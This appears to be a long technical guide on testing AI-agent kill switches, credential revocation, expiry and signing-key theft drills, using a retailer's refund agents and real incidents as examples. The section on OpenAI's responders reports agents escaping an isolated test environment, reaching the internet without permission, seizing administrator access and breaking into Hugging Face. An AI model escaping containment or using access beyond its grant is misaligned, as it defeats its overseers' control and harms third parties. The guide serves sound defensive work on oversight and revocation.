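Each score alone would rank a useless response first, but it is better not to average them. The company has to decide how many delayed refunds it would accept to prevent one wrong refund. The run without any response confirms that the false entry causes wrong refunds.

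The one refund that escaped quarantine is worth investigating. Perhaps a refund agent received the false status in a message, while the quarantine software traces only what agents read from memory.

The tester should repeat the test with the alert raised before any agent has read the entry. Stopping the lookup agent will then look much better, as blocking the schedule did in the lamp service, and a company that ran only this version could draw the wrong conclusion. The tester should count harmful e-mails as well as payments, and record any healthy case that the recovery procedure runs twice.

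Quarantine also has to end, so someone needs the authority to declare a corrected record clean, and the test should include that step. In the trial with coding agents, an agent that opened a stale document to repair it became contaminated again under Airlock's rules, and the software recalculated its restrictions 23 times during the repair.

### Which routes a stop covers

On November 3, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch". CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* describes the switch as cutting off access to chosen AI models and providers at a gateway, and lists the ability to do this by type of agent as "coming soon". This is narrower than the power CrowdStrike (2026) advertises to "terminate rogue agents at the root, with a human in control".

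EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) lists the controls CrowdStrike is still building, which cover employees' computers, cloud systems, identities, online business applications and browsers.

Cutting off the model is a reasonable first step, because an agent without a model cannot choose new actions. But other routes to an effect may stay open, and the retailer would have to test each of them:

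| Route that may stay open | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches a model through another gateway, or on its own machine | Give a test agent a second model connection, use the switch and watch for new requests |
| A script that the agent started earlier keeps running | Have the agent start a script that requests a $1 refund every minute, then use the switch |
| A payment is already waiting at the payment gateway | Use the switch while a refund is in the queue |
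| Another agent acts on what the stopped agent wrote | Run the quarantine test above |

If a kill switch works only by model or provider, stopping one bad refund agent may also stop every healthy agent that uses the same model. To be useful, a claim about a kill switch should therefore specify which routes the switch closes and which agents it should leave running.

### The responders at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline of what its own staff did.

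On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a test run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month earlier.

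On July 5, after an internal software service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they were running a rebuilt service with the known weakness blocked. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were reaching the internet again. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13.

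Another alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. The same delay at the refund company would mean 6,680 wrong refunds.

The June alert is the more troubling of the two because the run continued even though detection worked. A test that checked only whether the alert fired would have missed this failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to define in advance when odd behaviour counts as an incident and which actions isolate the agent. A company can rehearse its response by sending on-call staff a realistic alert, without telling them it is a test, and timing how long they take to stop a harmless agent. OpenAI is now building tools to halt whole categories of test runs, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the alert quickly.

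The July restart is harder to turn into a test. The rebuild blocked the weakness that responders had found, but the agents then used a different, unknown one. The rebuilt service would probably have passed a test that repeated the original attack, despite the remaining weakness. A half-open restart, which allows a few closely monitored runs and holds back the rest until those have stayed within bounds, might have worked better. Jake Williams, a member of IANS's faculty, criticises OpenAI for failing to add monitoring once it knew that agents were attacking the service.

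By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the model family was shut down. On July 29, they found one more version still running with little traffic. The retailer can test for a similar oversight by starting an eleventh refund agent that is missing from its inventory and checking whether the stop reaches it.

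## Testing revocation and expiry across delegated agents

Stopping an agent does not cancel its credentials. If the company shuts down the orchestrator, the agents it delegated to still hold signed permission to pay refunds and write to customers, and so does any script with a copy of that permission. The permission lasts until it expires on schedule or is revoked early.

Many companies seem unable to revoke an agent's access quickly. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 leaders, which the survey platform Gather ran in November 2026 for the vendor NewCore. About two in three could not cut an agent off in a single step. At most of their companies, agents can sign in as the employee they work for, so revoking those credentials would lock out the employee too.

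### What a cascade should remove

A revocation cascade should remove authority from every agent that depended on the revoked grant, and from no others. The retailer can work out which agents those are by drawing its delegations as a graph, in which each arrow means that one party passed authority to another:

```
company          → orchestrator
company          → warehouse agent
orchestrator     → lookup agent
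orchestrator     → refund agent
orchestrator     → e-mail agent
warehouse agent  → refund agent
refund agent     → retry worker
e-mail agent     → translation agent (run by another firm)
```

This section adds a warehouse agent, which reports goods that came back damaged and asks the refund agent to pay for them. The retry worker resubmits failed payments.

Suppose the company revokes the orchestrator's authority. Before the cut, arrows led from the company to all seven agents. Afterwards they lead only to the warehouse agent, the refund agent and the retry worker, so the other four should lose their authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give the general rule:

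target = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here G is the graph, e is the revoked delegation, and reach means every agent that the arrows connect to the company. The backslash subtracts the second set from the first. Simpler methods make mistakes in both directions:

| Method | Wrongly cut off | Wrongly left active |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | None | None |
| Revoke the orchestrator and everything downstream | Refund agent, retry worker | None |
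| The same, but only inside the company | Refund agent, retry worker | Translation agent |
| Revoke only the orchestrator's own credential | None | Lookup, e-mail and translation agents |

Over-revocation wrongly cuts off an agent and interrupts legitimate work, while under-revocation leaves an agent active when it should have lost its authority, which is a security failure.

The refund agent should keep only the permissions the warehouse agent gave it, so it may still pay for damaged goods but not for the orchestrator's customer cases. The company therefore needs a separate graph for each permission, and the tester needs two requests from the refund agent, one that should now fail and one that should still work.

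VERA's rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the company's policy required both the orchestrator and the warehouse agent to authorise a refund, losing either authorisation should stop the refund.

Griffiths and Wade described recursive revocation in 1976 for System R, an IBM research database whose users could pass permissions on to each other. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by whether they spread to later recipients, whether they override permissions granted by other people, and whether they block future grants.

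Under Griffiths and Wade's 1976 rule, revoking a grant should leave the permissions as if the grant had never existed, which can produce a different result from VERA's rule. Suppose the orchestrator delegated to the refund agent on Monday, the refund agent delegated to the retry worker on Tuesday, and the warehouse agent also delegated to the refund agent on Wednesday. If the orchestrator then revokes its grant, the retry worker loses its authority under the 1976 rule, because without that grant the refund agent would have had no authority to delegate on Tuesday. Under VERA's rule, the retry worker keeps its authority because a path still exists through the warehouse agent. Either rule is defensible, but the company has to choose one before a tester can say whether the retry worker's next payment is a failure.

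Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, and in 13 of them some agent had more than one source of authority. They then replayed 320 revocations in which a shared agent still had another source. Revoking everything downstream cut off the shared agent every time, while VERA's rule never cut it off. Both results follow from how the two rules are defined, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the tests don't show how often companies meet the problem. LangGraph applications by other developers give a better hint. Across 28 of them, 31 of 47 workflow graphs contained a step reached from more than one other step, though the graphs show only the order of the steps and not who delegated what.

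Revoking two delegations together can go wrong even when the software handles each one correctly. If the company revokes only the orchestrator's or only the warehouse agent's delegation to the refund agent, the refund agent stays in the graph because of the other. Software that evaluates each revocation separately and then combines the results will therefore remove no agents when the company revokes both, although the refund agent and the retry worker now have no source. Liu, Yu and Jiang tried this shortcut on random graphs, revoking two to four of a shared agent's sources at once, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Incident responders are likely to run into this because they tend to revoke many things in a hurry.

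### Work that outlives the credential

Revoking a credential stops new requests that present it, provided the enforcement point checks. It may do nothing about work that some system has already accepted:

- A refund from 13:59 sits in the payment provider's queue, and the provider won't check the agent's credential again.
- The refund agent has exchanged its credential for another one, which the revocation does not name.
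- A gateway has cached the decision that this agent may pay.
- An agent has scheduled a nightly job that pays outstanding refunds from the job's own account.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested which step stops a long-running agent's work. They started a worker program, waited until it had scheduled an action, and cancelled the task. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the action anyway.

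With cancellation alone, the late action went through in both runs. In another run, also retiring the authority at its source prevented new grants, but the scheduled action still went through. It failed only with the addition of a fence, a rule at the enforcement point that refuses anything under the old authority. The fence worked in both ordinary runs, after a restart, and against a second process that had opened its records before the revocation.

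Zhu and Wang programmed the worker to misbehave, and its actions were harmless entries in a local file. Their runs show which step blocks a late action, but not how often real agents submit one or whether a real payment provider would enforce the fence.

Their system gives one of three verdicts:

- **Finished** ("quiescent"): every listed enforcement point has a fence, and the system has accounted for all work under the old authority.
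- **Not finished**: something is known to be still live, such as an open task or a message in transit.
- **Cannot tell**: evidence is missing or contradictory.

A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "finished". If a payment provider offers no way to block old requests, list them or wait for them to expire, the verdict has to be "cannot tell" rather than a guess, even though this is inconvenient for anyone who wants to close an incident. A provider with a payment pending can look exactly like one without.

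Accurate reports from every system can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose the gateway reports an empty queue just after sending a payment, and the provider reports an empty queue just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but the payment is still in transit. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer its own identifier and require a matching record of its outcome.

They also deal with unfinished work at a shared agent. The refund agent may finish a payment it started for the orchestrator only if the system re-authorises that exact payment under the warehouse agent's authority. If a second source of authority were enough by itself, the warehouse agent's permission would cover payments it never authorised.

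### Delivered but not enforced

An identity server may report a successful revocation as soon as another machine has acknowledged the message. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that it can do so before the revocation is complete. The test used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways.

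The researchers then blocked one receiver from passing revocations to its four gateways, though it still acknowledged and stored every one. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 test calls went through and changed a file or a database. All 225 failed when the revocations reached the gateways normally, and again after the researchers removed the block. The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the four blocked gateways, so the result measures the damage from this fault, not how common it is.

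Results were less predictable when Liu, Yu and Zhang tested a live agent. They gave an agent running GPT-4.1-mini ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and none succeeded. When the revocation reached the receivers but not all the gateways, it made 344 more calls over 20 runs and caused 145 effects. It seems that agents tend to give up when their calls are refused, so few logged calls after a successful revocation are normal.

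Confirmation from the gateways is better evidence, but still not enough. A rule that trusted the gateways' receipts was tested in eight scenarios, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven incomplete revocations, and in three of those five, an effect had already happened. The researchers' own monitor also requires a separate check for effects over a fixed period, and a late receipt cannot clear a violation the monitor has already detected.

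### Revoke at the root, try at every leaf

The test itself is simple. The tester revokes authority at its source and then keeps trying to use it everywhere else.

1. From the graph, list the requests that should stop and the ones that should continue.
2. Confirm that all of them work before the revocation. Also put a refund in the queue, let the gateway cache a decision and schedule a nightly $1 refund to one of the company's own accounts.
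3. Revoke the orchestrator's authority and note the time.
4. Have every agent repeat its requests several times a second, through every gateway.
5. Record the last success of each request, and continue for a while after the refusals begin.
6. Check the bank account and the outgoing mail, both that day and after the nightly job.

Recording the last success matters because a revoked credential can fail at one server and then work at the next. The requests that should continue serve as the known-good inputs, which *Optional Traps* (2026) also includes. In its test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy service, and this triggered revocation of the attacker's access. The gateway refused the attacker's otherwise valid token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. That time is measured to the first refusal, which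 is reasonable for a single gateway but would be too optimistic for several.

Suppose the retailer's credentials last 300 seconds and the company revokes the orchestrator at 14:00:00. The results might look like this:

| Request | Should it stop? | Last success |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup agent reads an order | Yes | 14:00:04 |
| E-mail agent writes to a test customer | Yes | 14:00:06 |
| Refund agent pays a case from the orchestrator | Yes | 14:00:05 |
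| Refund agent pays a case from the warehouse agent | No | Still working |
| Translation agent opens a draft | Yes | 14:04:50 |
| Nightly job pays $1 | Yes | 02:00:00 the next day |

The translation agent last received a credential at 13:59:50 and stopped exactly when that credential expired, so the revocation probably never reached the other firm. The nightly job clearly failed the revocation test, and a tester who stopped monitoring at 17:00 would have missed the failure.

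### Delays at real providers

Google tells users who delete an API key that the key can no longer make requests. Joe Leon of the security company Aikido tested this by deleting keys and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Leon reports in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that the keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes. The decline was erratic. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a tester who tried the key once or twice could easily have concluded that it no longer worked. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix".

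Microsoft says its identity service, Entra, issues access tokens that last an hour by default. Most services validate a token by its signature and time limit, without checking with Entra whether it has been revoked. Microsoft has added continuous access evaluation to some services, so that Entra notifies them of events such as a disabled account. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

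Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) measured these delays for four services, with three trials per case and a request every ten seconds. Each trial stopped at the first refusal, so later requests could still have succeeded.

| Credential | How long it worked after revocation | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 | Leon |
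| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Entra token with fast revocation, SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | Insinuator |
| Entra token with fast revocation, Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | Insinuator |

Without fast revocation, an Entra token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes access. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources that Insinuator could check supported fast revocation. Even for those, the client program must request a revocable token, and Microsoft's own programs often don't.

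These measurements used ordinary user accounts, but an agent with its own identity would normally be a service principal, Entra's term for an identity that software uses. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 announcement of instant revocation for service principals. A company whose agents depend on instant revocation should measure the delay itself. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* similarly advises customers to verify that a change to AWS permissions has spread before production work relies on it.

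### Counting stale actions

Stale authority is permission that still works after it should have ended. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest a budget for it:

stale actions = action rate × (credential lifetime + propagation delay)

The two times add up because a server can keep issuing credentials until the revocation reaches it. If that takes 20 seconds, the server may issue a credential at the last moment, and that credential works for its full 300 seconds. At 5 actions a second, the worst case is 5 × (300 + 20) = 1,600 actions.

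If every gateway checked for revocation on each request, the credential's lifetime would no longer affect the worst case, which would be 100 requests (5 a second for 20 seconds). At the same rate, a Google API key that works for 23 minutes after deletion allows 6,900. The retailer's ten refund agents are slower, issuing 20 refunds a minute in total. In the original 320 seconds, they could pay about 107 refunds, or $5,300 at $50 each.

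A test refutes the budget if the agents complete more than 1,600 actions after the revocation. In that case, either one of the assumed numbers is wrong or some of the work never needed the credential. The retailer's nightly job doesn't need it, so shortening the credential's lifetime would not limit that job.

### Testing expiry

Expiry looks easier to test because nobody has to send a message. But several machines have to agree on the time, and each has to check it at the right moment. For a refund credential that lasts 300 seconds:

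| What the tester does | The test fails if |
|---|---|
| Sends a refund after 299 seconds | The gateway refuses it |
| Sends a refund after 301 seconds | Money moves |
| Sets one gateway's clock back 30 seconds and sends a refund after 310 seconds | Money moves |
| Sends a refund after 290 seconds, so that the gateway caches its decision, and another after 310 | The second refund goes through |
| Revokes the refund agent, then has it ask for a new credential | It gets one |
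| Gets approval for a refund, takes the payment tool offline until the approval lapses, then restores it | Money moves |

Many systems accept credentials for a few seconds past the limit to allow for small clock differences. For those systems, the 301-second test should move to just beyond that allowance. It also helps to decide in advance whether a refund that starts at 299 seconds and reaches the bank at 305 should go through, since either answer can be reasonable.

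A gateway with a slow clock accepts credentials after they expire, and one with a fast clock rejects them too early. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as proof that authority has ended only if the system has a trusted source of time and a stated limit on clock differences. Clock differences can also distort measurements, so Liu, Yu and Zhang required the clocks on all 16 of their machines to agree within 10 milliseconds. Otherwise, a measured delay of a second or two might only reflect a difference between two clocks.

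The renewal test is probably the most important one in the table. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions in Entra, the user's refresh tokens can no longer obtain new access tokens, but existing access tokens work until they expire, so access continues for a limited time. If an agent instead loses its access token but can still renew it, the agent will get another and keep its access indefinitely.

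Agents that were switched off during the revocation also need a test. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an offline agent that returns with an old grant, and an agent restored from an earlier version that regains its old identity and the budget it had already spent, along with its code. In the paper's design, a restored agent counts as a new one and inherits nothing. The retailer can test both cases by switching a refund agent off before the revocation and back on afterwards, and by restoring another from the previous day's backup.

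### Heartbeats and short lifetimes

Revocation messages can get lost, so some designs make authority end unless someone keeps renewing it. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, does this with signed messages called heartbeats:

1. The orchestrator signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds and sends it to the agents below it.
2. An agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each request.
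3. The gateway checks the signature with a stored key and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It doesn't have to contact anyone.
4. When the company stops the orchestrator, the heartbeats stop too, and the agents' requests soon fail.

After revocation, an agent can keep acting for at most the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock difference. With Deochake's recommended settings, this limit is about 40 seconds, so an agent taking 5 actions a second could take 200 stale actions instead of 1,600. In one test, the cut-off reached 49 agents across four levels of delegation within the predicted time.

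Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement by comparing the 40 seconds with a one-hour token that nobody checks for revocation. Compared with a five-minute certificate, which the paper also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The guarantee fails if an attacker copies the orchestrator's signing key. A network fault that delays heartbeats also stops healthy agents along with revoked ones, so a tester should delay some heartbeats on purpose and count the legitimate refunds that fail.

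With heartbeats, each credential is tied to one parent, so the shared refund agent would need two, one that depends on the orchestrator and another that depends on the warehouse agent. This is extra work, but it makes the source of authority for each payment explicit.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) includes four ways to keep agents' permissions up to date: sending changes at once, granting permission for a limited time, checking on demand, and limiting the number of uses. Each has its own weakness:

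| Method | What limits stale authority | What to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Send revocations at once | Delivery time | A lost message that nobody notices |
| Short lifetime | Time left on the credential | Renewal by a revoked agent |
| Heartbeat | Maximum age of a heartbeat | Healthy agents that stop when heartbeats are late |
| Check on demand | Age of any cached answer | Legitimate work that stops when the check is unavailable |
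| Limited uses | Number of uses left | Two gateways that both accept the last use |

A limit on uses is the only one of these controls that doesn't get weaker as agents get faster. A credential good for ten refunds lets an agent issue at most ten after its authority is revoked, whether it takes an hour or a second to issue them.

Checking for revocations at intervals is a practical compromise. The Sovereign Execution Broker, a gateway for agents' actions, checks every five seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports that, after a revocation, the gateway took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing every request.

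Short lifetimes and explicit revocation work best together, because each limits the damage when the other fails. Microsoft lets some tokens with fast revocation last up to 28 hours, on the reasoning that they should not need to expire so soon. Insinuator found such tokens at 7 of the 33 resources. In the retailer's test, the revocation never reached the translation agent, but a 300-second limit ended its access within five minutes. With a 28-hour token, the agent would have kept its access until six o'clock the next evening.

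## Rehearsing the theft of a key

A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. A thief who copies the key that signs the retailer's credentials can make new ones that the retailer has no record of.

The retailer's credential service signs each credential with a private key, and the gateways check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the private key can forge credentials with any agent name, permission and time limit. The signature check doesn't identify who used the key, so the forgeries pass just as genuine credentials do. Short lifetimes don't help much, because the thief can sign a new credential every five minutes.

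The remedy is to make every gateway stop trusting the key, which also cuts off the retailer's genuine agents until they get new credentials.

### Stolen tokens and a stolen key

Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens used for those connections, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, they used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

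Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce and published a notice on August 20 asking customers to reconnect. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft did not mention the token theft in the notice. Google disclosed it on August 26. A customer who relied only on the notice would have had little reason to check for stolen data before then.

These thieves could use only tokens that already existed, so revoking a token ended the access it gave, but finding every token was difficult. The security company Wiz notes that the intruders also read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's e-mail connection, and advises customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

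In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several sources link to the Chinese government, read e-mail at 22 organisations and in about 500 personal accounts. It took about 60,000 e-mails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group signed its own login tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. Revoking one victim's tokens would have achieved little, because the group could sign more.

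Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type after a major cloud outage linked to the manual replacement process. The pause is understandable, but a company that is afraid to replace keys routinely will probably struggle to do it in an emergency. Microsoft also had no system to warn staff about old keys still in use. By the time of the Board's report, it still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

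### An inventory of keys

The retailer's control plane depends on at least five kinds of key:

| Key | Normal use | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential signing | Signs the agents' credentials | Pose as any agent, with any permission |
| Policy signing | Signs the rules that the gateways load | Replace the refund rules |
| Approval signing | Signs an employee's decision | Release refunds above $500 that no employee has seen |
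| Model provider | Identifies the retailer to the company that runs the AI model | Use the model at the retailer's expense, and perhaps read stored data |
| Log signing | Shows that nobody has altered the log | Rewrite the log and sign the false version |

A thief who stole only the credential-signing key would still face the other controls. The policy engine would hold any refund above $500, and the spending breaker would open once refunds passed $12,000 in an hour. A thief who also had the approval-signing key could get past the $500 limit, which is a good reason to keep the two keys on separate machines. A thief couldn't move money with the log-signing key, but its theft would make the log unreliable just when the company needs it to find forgeries.

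The model-provider key is a shared secret, like a password, so the retailer can cancel it with the provider. The payment credential inside the gateway is similar but far more dangerous if stolen, because anyone who has it can bypass the control plane.

The inventory should also record which machines can read each key, because a thief may take several keys at once. LiteLLM is a gateway package that passes agents' requests to many model providers. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two poisoned versions of it to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, but its warning covers anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours.

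The malicious code looked for environment variables (where programs often keep model-provider keys), cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. Users of its official Docker image were not affected because that image installs a fixed version of each package. LiteLLM believes the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process.

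### The drill

The retailer can rehearse the theft of its credential-signing key, first in staging and then in production. Beforehand, the tester signs 20 forged credentials that the issuing service never records. Each one permits only $1 refunds to an account the company owns. Having the key gives the tester an advantage over outside investigators. The US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to recreate the Storm-0558 attack but could not reproduce the forged tokens because it did not have the key.

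The clock starts when someone first reports the loss.

| Step | Measurement | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the key lost | Time from the first report to the decision | Nobody knows who may decide, or staff wait for proof |
| Find everything that trusts it | Share of those places on the first list | Staff list the gateways and forget a partner or an old script |
| Issue a new key | Time until it is ready, and whether it differs from the old one | Staff renew the paperwork but keep the same key |
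| Distribute trust in it | Share of places that accept a credential signed with the new key | One place is offline, or its owner ignores the message |
| Reject the old key | Last success of a forged credential, anywhere | Some places trust both keys, or have cached old decisions |
| Search for forged credentials | Share of the 20 forgeries found, and false alarms | No record of genuine credentials to compare against |
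| Restore service | Time until every genuine agent works, and any refunds lost or paid twice | Agents need a valid old credential to ask for a new one |

### Finding everything, and telling people

DigiCert is a certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. In July 2024 it discovered that it had accepted some proofs of domain ownership that lacked a required underscore. No theft was involved, and DigiCert (2024) called the odds of a resulting mix-up "practically negligible". But industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, and it told customers that "no extensions or delays are permitted."

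The revocation took five days. It covered 83,267 certificates, according to the public incident thread *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), and The Hacker News (2024) reports that they belonged to 6,807 customers. DigiCert messaged those customers about 20 hours after its first public report. Only one team could extract the list of affected certificates, and that team was not readily available. DigiCert says the work went quickly once it reached the team.

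Some customers mistook the e-mail for phishing, and most had no automatic way to replace a certificate. One obtained a court order forbidding the revocation. After DigiCert agreed to extend the deadline, so many customers claimed special circumstances that it ran out of time to assess the claims.

DigiCert counted its 24 hours from when it had the list, and the thread shows that the rules were ambiguous about when to start. A drill timed that way would leave out getting the list, which is one of the slowest steps.

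### Replacing the key and rejecting the old one

The Heartbleed bug, which became public on April 7, 2014, let attackers read the memory of many web servers, sometimes including the server's private key, without leaving a trace. Owners of affected sites had to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate. *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Dumitraș, 2014) notes that attacks began within 21.5 hours of the disclosure.

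*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) tracked the certificates of the million most popular web domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. Even when they replaced a certificate, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so anyone who had stolen its key could still pose as the site. Netcraft found more than 30,000 cases in which owners revoked the old certificate but reused its private key for the new one, so a stolen key would still work.

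Most of these owners had no sign that anyone had taken their key, so they may have felt less urgency than a company that knows of a theft. But such a company could easily make the same mistakes. In the drill, the tester should compare the old and new keys and keep using the forged credentials after staff report that they have finished.

Revocation can also fail under load. After Heartbleed, some of the lists of revoked certificates that browsers check grew a hundredfold and stopped responding. Many browsers accept a certificate when they cannot reach the list, so they may accept a revoked one when the list is overloaded.

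### One run

The retailer's key has eight users: four gateways, the memory store, the approval queue, the e-mail service and the firm that runs the translation agent. A first run might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The tester reports that the key has appeared on a public website |
| 9:25 | The security manager declares it lost |
| 10:10 | Staff have listed seven of the eight places |
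| 10:20 | The new key is ready |
| 10:45 | All seven accept it |
| 10:50 | All seven refuse the old key |
| 11:30 | All ten refund agents are working with new credentials |
| 13:40 | The translation firm refuses the old key |

Forged refunds worked for 110 minutes. Staff spent 70 minutes deciding and making the list, and ten creating the new key, so faster cryptographic equipment would save little time. A current list of what trusts each key would save much more, and it would have included the translation firm.

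The retailer could also have set its gateways to refuse the old key at 9:25. This would have ended the forged refunds 85 minutes sooner but kept the agents idle for 85 minutes longer. That tradeoff is worthwhile for refunds, because customers can wait until lunchtime, but it might not be for an agent that helps run a hospital. DigiCert extended its deadline partly because its customers included critical infrastructure.

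A third option is to have the gateways look up each credential in the issuing service's records during the changeover. Forged credentials won't be in the records, so the gateways can reject them while genuine agents keep working and staff distribute the new key. This works only if the thief cannot alter the records and the gateways can handle the extra lookups. Staff should test both conditions beforehand. The lookup should compare the whole credential, since a thief could put a genuine credential's number on a forgery.

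The staff found 15 of the 20 forgeries. They caught all 12 that named invented agents but only three of the eight that used a real agent's name, because they searched the logs by name. Comparing every credential in the logs with the issuing records would have caught the rest.

Rejecting the key makes later forgeries easier to spot. Once Microsoft had invalidated the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery. Storm-0558 kept trying to use the key, and those attempts helped Microsoft work out the extent of the intrusion. The retailer should therefore log each refused request along with the key used to sign it. At first, this will produce some false alarms from genuine agents that haven't switched to the new key.

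Past forgeries are harder to investigate because the evidence may be gone. Microsoft based its published start date for the intrusion on logs kept for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion could have begun earlier. The retailer also has to check what the thief did with each forged credential, because a thief who exchanged one for a genuine credential signed with a different key would keep that access after the old key stopped working.

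### What certificate authorities must rehearse

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, requires every authority that issues website certificates to have a mass revocation plan and test it every year. Its *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed with 29 of 30 issuers in favour and one abstaining. Since December 1, 2025, authorities have had to state publicly that they maintain and test such a plan.

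The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* lists nine things the plan must include, such as measurable conditions for activating it, current contact details for customers, named roles and a timetable for each stage. The test can be a tabletop discussion, a simulation or an exercise in a separate environment, but it must not revoke certificates that customers are using.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had considered a tougher rule. The draft in its *MRSP 3.0* would have made authorities revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. The softer rule is easy to defend, since revoking a working certificate can take down the website of someone who did nothing wrong, but a discussion reveals much less than a real revocation. A discussion could have shown DigiCert that it depended on one team, if the organiser had asked for the list at an awkward hour, but not how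 many customers would ignore the e-mail.

Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* requires an independent assessor to review a certificate authority's mass revocation plan and the evidence from tests. Its sample plan takes effect when an authority loses a private key or has to revoke at least 100 certificates.

NIST's general guidance on key management applies to any organisation that uses cryptographic keys, including the retailer. It recommends a written recovery plan that lists the keys, the people to notify, the people who will do the work and how to obtain new keys. It also recommends monitoring the process to confirm that every affected key is replaced. The retailer can test more of its plan than a certificate authority can, because it owns nearly all the systems that trust its key.

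### Without warning

In the run above, the tester told everyone what had happened. Real thieves don't, and recognising the theft can take longer than the recovery.

The State Department reported suspicious activity to Microsoft on June 16, 2023. The department had noticed it only because it paid for a more detailed log and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used compromised devices or stolen passwords. During the investigation, between June 21 and 24, the intruders got into six more State Department accounts. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24 and realised two days later that they had been forging tokens.

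A surprise drill should therefore start with a clue instead of an announcement. The tester uses a forged credential to pay a $1 refund in the name of an agent that was switched off at the time, then waits. If the staff revoke that credential, the tester signs another and repeats the process. The tester records how many rounds and hours pass before someone suspects that the key has been stolen. Staff who have only practised revocation may go through several rounds, briefly thinking each time that they have succeeded.

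It's worth running one of these drills on a weekend, because Zhang and colleagues found that revocations dropped sharply on Saturdays and Sundays, even just after the Heartbleed announcement. At least one manager has to know about the drill and be able to stop it. The payment provider should also have advance notice, since it may otherwise freeze the retailer's real account.

### When the recovery needs the lost key

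Recovery may depend on the stolen key itself. Suppose engineers need a credential signed by that key to log in to the tool that updates the gateways. Once the gateways and the tool reject the key, nobody can finish installing the new one. The on-call list may also be in a system that uses the same login.

Unavailable staff can also delay the new key, for example if opening the key store requires two employees and one is on a plane.

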